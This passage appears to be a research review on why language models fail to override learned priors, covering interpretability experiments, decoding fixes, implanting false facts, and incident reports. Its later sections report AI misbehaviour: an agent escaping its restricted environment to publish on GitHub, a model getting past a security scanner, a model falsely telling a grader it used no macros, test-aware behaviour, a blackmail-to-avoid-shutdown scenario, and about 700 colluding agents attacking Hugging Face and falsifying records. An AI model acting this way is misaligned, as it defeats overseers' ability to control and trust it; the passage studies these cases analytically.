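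The instruction typically raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations, while the probe's reading moved by no more than about one. Real examples, such as actual Python code, moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's list. The instruction seems to have added a label without changing how the model represented the text.

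If instructions generally work this way, telling a model to go only by the image might activate words such as "image" and "count" while leaving its representation of the dog unchanged. But the probe tested only one direction for each property, and the instruction may have changed others. It is also reasonable for a model to keep representing JavaScript as JavaScript when asked to imagine it is something else, since it would have trouble reading the code if it didn't.

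### Tasks that ignore the J-space

A label in the J-space can affect an answer only if the computation that produces the answer uses it. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and several tasks, without ever naming the language. They swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of each question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
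|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (a French sentence interrupts the Spanish) | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the reports and inferences in essentially every trial but had almost no effect on the last two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often across all the tasks, including those two. The swap probably didn't miss the right representation in those two, because it worked on the same passages when the question required a report.

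In a similar experiment with 11 passages, the model continued text with line breaks at a regular width. It broke the new lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently had information about line length throughout, but it used the J-space only when it had to report the length or work something out from it.

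The researchers call tasks automatic if they don't depend on the J-space. When they ablated the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in ordinary text, most predictions changed little. In the examples they show of predictions that did change, the model still wrote fluently, but its prediction reflected a generic expectation instead of what it had inferred from the passage. The J-space therefore seems to help a model depart from its learned prior about what usually comes next. The ablation hurt performance on mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text contained results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

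### Avoiding a word and saying it

A model told not to say a word may still have to represent it in order to avoid it. The researchers tested this with 63 descriptions that each implied a concept without naming it, such as one that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. For that description, they asked the model to name either the country described or a different one, then ablated the J-lens vector for "France" at different depths.

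Ablating the France vector at late layers, roughly 75% to 92% of the way through the network, made the model less likely to say "France" in response to either question. Ablating it at earlier layers, from 38% to 54%, barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word, from a low starting rate. Ablating another country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

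Activating a forbidden concept can therefore help as well as harm, because the model seems to use the earlier representation to avoid the word. This would help explain Rana's finding that a ban mentioning "Paris" could still make that answer much less likely. The ban's effect at the answer position also built up late in that model, which would be consistent with the model first identifying the forbidden word and then suppressing it. But the two studies used different models and methods. For all 63 descriptions, the model could also already both name the concept and avoid naming it, so the result doesn't show what goes wrong when avoidance fails in ordinary use.

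### Whether automatic processing explains failed overrides

Instructions can evidently redirect automatic processes, even if swapping one J-lens vector doesn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that appear to be automatic, yet Rana's bans succeeded on about half of the highest-pressure prompts, many of which required little more than recall. Language models also readily continue a Spanish passage in French when a user asks them to. These results count against the general rule that instructions can't change well-practised habits because instructions act on the J-space and the habits run without it.

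None of these studies has traced a failed override from start to finish. The experiments on the J-space mostly examined tasks that Claude performed correctly. The studies of forbidden words and false statements did examine failures, but in other models and without the J-lens, so we don't know whether the habits that overrode the instructions bypassed the J-space. The researchers also can't yet predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. If they can call a task automatic only after ablating the J-space and finding no effect, they can't use that label to predict which instructions will fail.

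A more direct test would use one model and a set of questions on which the same instruction sometimes works and sometimes fails. For each question, researchers could record whether the instruction's content enters the J-space and whether the habitual answer survives when they ablate the J-space. The results would support the explanation if the instruction appeared in the J-space equally often in successes and failures, but only the successes depended on the J-space. If the instruction were missing from the J-space in the failures, the problem would lie earlier, in how the model processed the request.

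## Experiments that weaken a learned prior

Which remedies work is evidence about why instructions fail to override a prior. If adding one sentence to the prompt makes a model count correctly, the model could already count, but if only retraining helps, it may have lacked the ability. However, a remedy can also work for reasons unrelated to the original cause of the failure.

### Telling a model not to rely on its prior

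Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model three tasks with one right answer per question: counting identical letters, decoding a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet, and forming a word from the first letters of other words. The model favoured common answers. It counted best when the number of letters was a multiple of ten, and got most other lengths wrong every time. In one cipher, it decoded all seven letters of "infidel" correctly but then answered "infield".

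The researchers added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples, then tested it only on questions whose answers were missing from those examples.

| Version of the model | Counting | Cipher | First letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
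| Fine-tuned, all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about the letters, so its success on two of the tasks means that the model had an ability it wasn't using. The sentence helped little with the cipher. Perhaps it makes the model work through the letters instead of guessing, which wouldn't help if the model has already worked through them and goes wrong at the last step, as it did with "infidel".

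Fine-tuning helped on all three tasks, but it could have taught the model a skill instead of weakening a prior. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the model on two tasks whose answers are too rare in ordinary text to be habits, including multiplying three-digit numbers, and it improved less. Multiplication may be harder to learn than picking out first letters, so the remaining counting errors are better evidence that the prior weakened. After fine-tuning, counting accuracy no longer peaked at multiples of ten and instead fell as the lists got longer.

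### Searching for the prior layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the layers that contain the prior. They asked the model to guess a cipher's answer before it had seen the encoded text, so its scores for possible words reflected little except the prior. They then gave it 10,000 real ciphers and used the logit lens to read each layer's scores for the same words. To compare the two rankings, they used Spearman's correlation, which can be written as

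ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. If the prior ranks three words 1, 2, 3 and a layer ranks them 2, 1, 3, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

At most layers, the ranking correlated with the prior on nearly every question or on almost none. The prior may therefore act at particular layers, while other layers contain the answer without the prior. But a layer that looks free of the prior might contain it in a form the logit lens can't read. The success of fine-tuning a single early layer also doesn't show that the prior was in that layer, because changing an early layer changes the input to all the later ones.

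Simple linear methods failed. Probes had 0% accuracy on answers they had not seen in training. Earlier work had found a direction that controlled whether a model relied on its prompt or its memory. Steering along that direction left counting at 9.5% and first letters at 3.9%, both below the original model's scores. This prior seems to have a more complicated representation than the traits that persona vectors control.

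### Showing the model examples

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* gave models up to 32 example pictures with correct answers before asking about a new one. Where possible, half the examples were altered pictures. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy across five tasks rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on normal ones. On pictures of animals with altered legs, Gemma-4 31B's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 70.1%.

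The researchers also stated the prior explicitly by putting a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question. Without examples, this lowered counting accuracy across normal and altered animals from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 examples, the drop was smaller, from 53.7% to 51.0%.

Examples might help by showing the model that its task is to count, or by making animals with unusual numbers of legs seem more likely. In Qwen3-VL 32B, 16 examples of counting plain shapes raised accuracy on animals from 32.1% to 43.5%, while examples of animals raised it to 54.4%. The shapes contained no evidence about unusual animals, so about half the improvement seems to have come from showing the model what to do. The altered animals may have produced much of the rest by weakening the prior, which would also help explain why the model's accuracy on normal animals fell by 7.0 points. Blank example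 pictures lowered accuracy to 28.4%, which rules out the longer prompt as the cause of the improvement.

In another test, the researchers gave no examples but blocked the model's attention to the parts of a picture that identified the animal. Counting accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. Recognising the animal therefore caused some of the errors. This fits the evidence that models recall a fact soon after identifying its subject.

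Examples were less useful when the model was bad at the task. They helped less with four or five legs than with fewer, and they didn't reliably help with 8 to 16 plain shapes, where prior knowledge about animals couldn't influence the answer. The five-legged dog is therefore hard both because the model expects four legs and because it is bad at counting that many. Sixteen or more example pictures can also push a prompt past 100,000 tokens, which may be why a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, fell from 95.0% to 23.3% on counting circles.

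### Amplifying the instruction's effect

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, change only the last step, in which the model turns scores into a choice of token. They run the model once with the full prompt and once without the instruction, then combine the scores:

L = L_O + α(L_O − L_W)

L_O is a token's score with the original prompt, L_W is its score with the weakened prompt, and α sets how far to extrapolate. Context-aware decoding (Shi et al., 2024) uses an equivalent formula to handle conflicts between a document and what a model learned in training.

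The formula also works on log-odds. In the earlier illustration, the log-odds of the habitual answer were +6 without the instruction and +2 with it. At a weight of 1, the result is 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, so the probability of the habitual answer falls from 88% with the instruction alone to 12%.

The method can work even when an instruction seems to have had no effect. Douglas and colleagues say that a model has a strong prior if its output probabilities are almost the same with and without the instruction. They measure the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose an instruction lowers the probability of the habitual answer from 99.9% to 99%. The gap is only 0.009, but the log-odds have fallen from 6.9 to 4.6. At a weight of 2, the method lowers them to about zero, which is a probability of about 50%.

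In one task, the prompt asked for six symbols alternating between A and B, except that the last must not be B, and then supplied "A, B, A, B, A,". On tasks like this, Mistral 7B's average probability of a correct ending was 3.4% normally, 19.9% at a weight of 1 and 34.5% at a weight of 2. Across 11 models and four kinds of task, a weight of 2 improved results in 41 of the 44 combinations. All the models are now old, and the method works only when someone can separate the instruction from the rest of the prompt.

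A larger weight isn't always better. If each run's log-odds contain an independent random error of typical size σ, the error in the result is

σ√((1 + α)² + α²)

or 2.2σ at a weight of 1 and 3.6σ at a weight of 2. Extrapolation can also overshoot when the habitual answer is right. Suppose a picture shows a normal dog, and an instruction to go only by the image lowers the log-odds of "four" from +6 to +5 because it hints at something unusual. The result is 5 − α, so any weight above 5 makes the model answer wrongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did slightly better on the alternating symbols at a weight of 1 (29.4%, up from 28.5%) but worse at 2 (24.4%). The instruction had already changed its predictions a great deal, so there may have been no strong prior to correct.

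The formula can only amplify an effect that has reached the output. If an instruction lowered the log-odds against "five" for the five-legged dog from +6 to +5.8, "five" would win only at a weight above 29, and at that weight the random error would be about 42σ. When a ban makes the forbidden word more likely, as some of Rana's did, extrapolation makes it more likely still. If the ban raises the word's log-odds from +2 to +3, a weight of 1 raises them to +4.

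### Training a false fact into the weights

Retraining can change the prior itself, so the user doesn't need to give an instruction. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with false facts in *Believe It or Not*. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, each starting with a marker, and on 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without the marker and the web texts, the model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

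The researchers compared this with two methods that take fewer resources: the most effective of 20 system prompts written to be convincing, and AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly to replace individual facts. Both the documents and the prompt led models to use the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would give up a false fact that came from either training documents or a system prompt. In one test, they told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Models with only a system prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. Longer reasoning didn't consistently lead models to reject it either. In one case, a model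 trained on the cake documents acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

This training was least effective at implanting claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used the law in physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Plausible claims about recent events, such as a golfer's decision in 2022 not to join a new league, were easier to implant. Strong priors therefore resist retraining as well as instructions.

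Truth probes were a misleading measure of how firmly the models held these facts. Whether the false fact came from the documents or the prompt, an ordinary probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, yet the prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. The researchers then trained stricter probes, using a smaller model with 20 implanted false facts and 20 implanted true ones. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

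### One model for many facts

Training a model separately on each fact is impractical if researchers want to test many. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false facts, putting each fact in a tag before its documents. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted an answer as a success only if it followed the fact without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. The success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

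This measure is stricter than an ordinary user would need, since someone who just wants an override would also accept answers that cite the prompt. In a smaller experiment, the original model followed the fact 30% of the time, but only 8% of the time without citing the prompt. The change was also less durable than training on a single fact, as the model gave up the fact more often when a user twice said that the answer was wrong.

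Results from the J-lens suggested that the training had changed more than the model's wording. When Sutradhar and Roger gave the original model a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in its middle layers. In the trained model, these words were about as weak as they were for true facts. But the researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, so it may have missed doubts that the trained model represented differently. They also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt, which may have taught it only to hide where the fact came from.

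Training on a single false fact made the models worse at judging whether a named thing was real or fictional, including invented places such as the Ondari River. Their scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge hardly changed. The model trained on many facts kept most of this ability to tell real from fictional, perhaps because its training tied each false fact to a tag and also included true facts and ordinary questions.

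## Reports from released models and laboratory incidents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a prior and an instruction that conflicted with it. Outside experiments, somebody notices odd behaviour first and then has to find the cause. Almost anything a model does wrong can be described as a habit from training, so a learned prior is a convincing explanation only when investigators find what in the training favoured the behaviour, or trace the behaviour through the model's activations.

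### An answer the model could not stop giving

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on tests of the model before its release. One training problem asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 cm², but the training had wrongly given a higher reward for 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48. It described typing 48 as an accident, then gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with such errors.

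The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. The graph linked "48" to a feature for saying 48 that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem, described 48 as the standard answer. There is evidence, then, of both a faulty reward and a route inside the model from the problem to the memorised answer. Suppressing the "say 48" feature and getting 24 would be stronger evidence, because an attribution graph only estimates causes. In this case, the prior overrode the model's own reasoning rather than a user's instruction.

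A similar-looking error had a different cause. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately, but the model said that the tool had returned 491. Early analysis found features related to deception, which alone would have suggested the wrong cause. The attribution graph showed that the model had calculated 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's output. 491 was not a learned prior, since the model had worked it out from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions only from the point where it gave the false report, so the model probably noticed the discrepancy without having planned to deceive.

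### English questions answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. One prompt was a despairing message from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to explain the switch, because an activation oracle's output mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five conversations, each with a different reply language, descriptions of the activations mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it.

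These early references suggested that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's native language from faint traces of translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data that matched this description. This is unusually good evidence for a reading method, because the reading led to a prediction that researchers could check outside the model. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would show whether they caused all of the switching.

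Training can also lead a model to refer to instructions that are missing from its prompt. Anthropic had earlier published an experiment in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted the model to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. When researchers used the same prompt format without those instructions, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to them anyway, though it refused to follow them. The final version rarely referred to them, but an activation oracle still mentioned Jones Foods when applied to a normal reply. This evidence is inconclusive because the oracle was a retrained copy of an early Opus 4.6 and may have recognised the format from its own training.

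### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes evidence of this from Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took a harmful action in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but in over 80% of them its output described the scenario as a possible test. When researchers steered the model away from directions linked to this suspicion, it took the harmful action in 0–5% of cases under most settings and in 8–9% at most. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

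Opus 4.6 often did not mention being tested, so researchers used an NLA to look for unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. According to Anthropic, they found signs of it on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, and under 1% in conversations from claude.ai users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

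The 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure of being in a test, or that it suspected one 26% of the time. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies and had an automatic grader check the NLA's description at each one. A single flagged description was enough to count the whole transcript. If each description has an independent chance q of being flagged, then

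share of transcripts counted = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A share of 26% requires a q of only about 0.6%, and a share under 1% requires a q below about 0.02%. These values are rough because flags probably cluster in certain transcripts. Still, the share can differ greatly between benchmark problems and real conversations even if nearly all the descriptions in both contain no sign of suspicion.

False alarms could explain the difference only if they were more common on benchmarks, which is possible. Some flagged descriptions named SWE-bench, and a model can recognise a famous set of problems without concluding that somebody is testing it. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but this agreement shows only that the grader classified the text reliably, not that the NLA's descriptions were accurate.

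Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. They rewrote the prompts in eleven tests to look more like real requests. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every test, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested also changed the measure as expected. This check is weaker because the NLA may simply have described the vector the researchers added.

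The measure also depends on the tool. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly voiced suspicion. But the system card reports very high rates of unspoken suspicion in the blackmail test, using an activation oracle and the same 50-token rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure only to compare tests or conditions.

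### Em dashes, goblins and the wrong year

Complaints about ignored instructions are common, but most include no evidence about the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes after users told it not to. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid them if users put the request in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that the company confirmed the change. Digital Trends warned that a request typed into the chat might still fail.

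A learned habit could explain this, but so could a fault in how the model handled custom instructions. A style instruction also has to work many times in one reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply has 40 places where an em dash would fit, and the instruction works 98% of the time at each. The chance of at least one em dash is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Users would see the instruction fail in more than half of replies even though it worked at nearly every place, so the complaints are poor evidence of how strong the prior was. Users still had to ask the model to avoid em dashes, so the announcement describes an improvement in following instructions rather than a weaker habit.

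From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared replies to the same training tasks and found that those with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher on the reward for the Nerdy personality in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

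The reward applied only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures also increased without that personality, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which developers trained later models partly on earlier models' replies. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, and its training data contained many such mentions. This is good evidence that training caused the habit, but measuring how much the reward contributed would require comparing training runs with and without it.

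The goblin case is weaker evidence about overrides. OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its programming tool, never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction from a report in Wired. Naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it, as in some of Rana's experiments, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often the instruction worked.

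In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described how Google's Gemini 3 refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of faking the evidence he showed it. It accepted the date after he turned on its search tool. A model whose training text ends in 2024 would expect the year to be 2024. But it may also have learned to expect tricks from users, and this anecdote doesn't show which of the two priors caused the refusal.

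### When disobedience has several explanations

The cause matters more when a model takes actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures of an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step when they met the restrictions.

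The model may have forgotten the Slack instruction or misread which instruction took priority. It may have learned from training that it should complete every step of a task, whatever gets in the way. Or it may have been pursuing a goal that publication served, such as recognition for its result. These explanations can be separated by changing the task, because they predict different behaviour:

| Change to the task | Forgot or misread the instruction | Learned to finish every step | Pursued publication |
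|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat "only to Slack" just before the upload | Posts only to Slack | May still post to GitHub | May still post to GitHub |
| Remove the GitHub step from the benchmark's instructions | Posts only to Slack | Posts only to Slack | May look for another way to publish |
| Replace the GitHub step with a blocked step that publishes nothing | May try to complete it | Keeps trying to complete it | Has little reason to keep trying |

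Researchers could also read the model's activations at the moment of the upload to see whether they still contained the Slack instruction. If they did, the model probably hadn't forgotten the instruction, though it could have misjudged which instruction mattered more. Researchers could test the effect of training by comparing versions of the model saved before and after it learned to work on long tasks. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigations of such incidents to cover whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs.

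OpenAI's report contains some evidence for more than one explanation. Its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks, and training them to remember kept them following instructions for longer, so forgetting probably causes some failures. But in another incident, a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and a security scanner blocked it. The model then got past the scanner and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. Forgetting can't explain this behavior, but a habit of finishing tasks or a goal could.

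A case from the training of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, is also evidence against forgetting as the explanation. The model was told not to use macros (stored sets of commands), but it used one and added a line to its code saying that it hadn't. The false statement shows that the model still represented the rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. If that is right, the model was trying to get a good grade, but such claims are hard to verify.

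### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat the program that would score them.

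The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tried to falsify their own records, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, though all the ones METR saw were small.

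The transcripts make some explanations less likely. Agents joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks, so misreading their tasks doesn't explain their behaviour well. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, which an agent with only a habit of finishing its own task would have had little reason to do. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. That looks like the pursuit of a shared goal, but the agents may have picked up both the goal and their ways of cooperating from the messages they read, and training may have taught them to persist.

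The investigators worked from what the agents wrote and did, not from their activations. Henry reports that neither "activation" nor "interpretability" appears in METR's 91 pages. Activations might have helped to show whether an agent's stated reasons were the ones that affected its actions. Anyone with a model's weights and the exact text it processed can recompute them, even if nobody saved them at the time. But Henry quotes METR as writing that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

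Reading the activations would also have been slow. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators would have had to choose a few passages, probably by reading the transcripts first. A probe could have covered far more text, but it would have detected only concepts chosen in advance.
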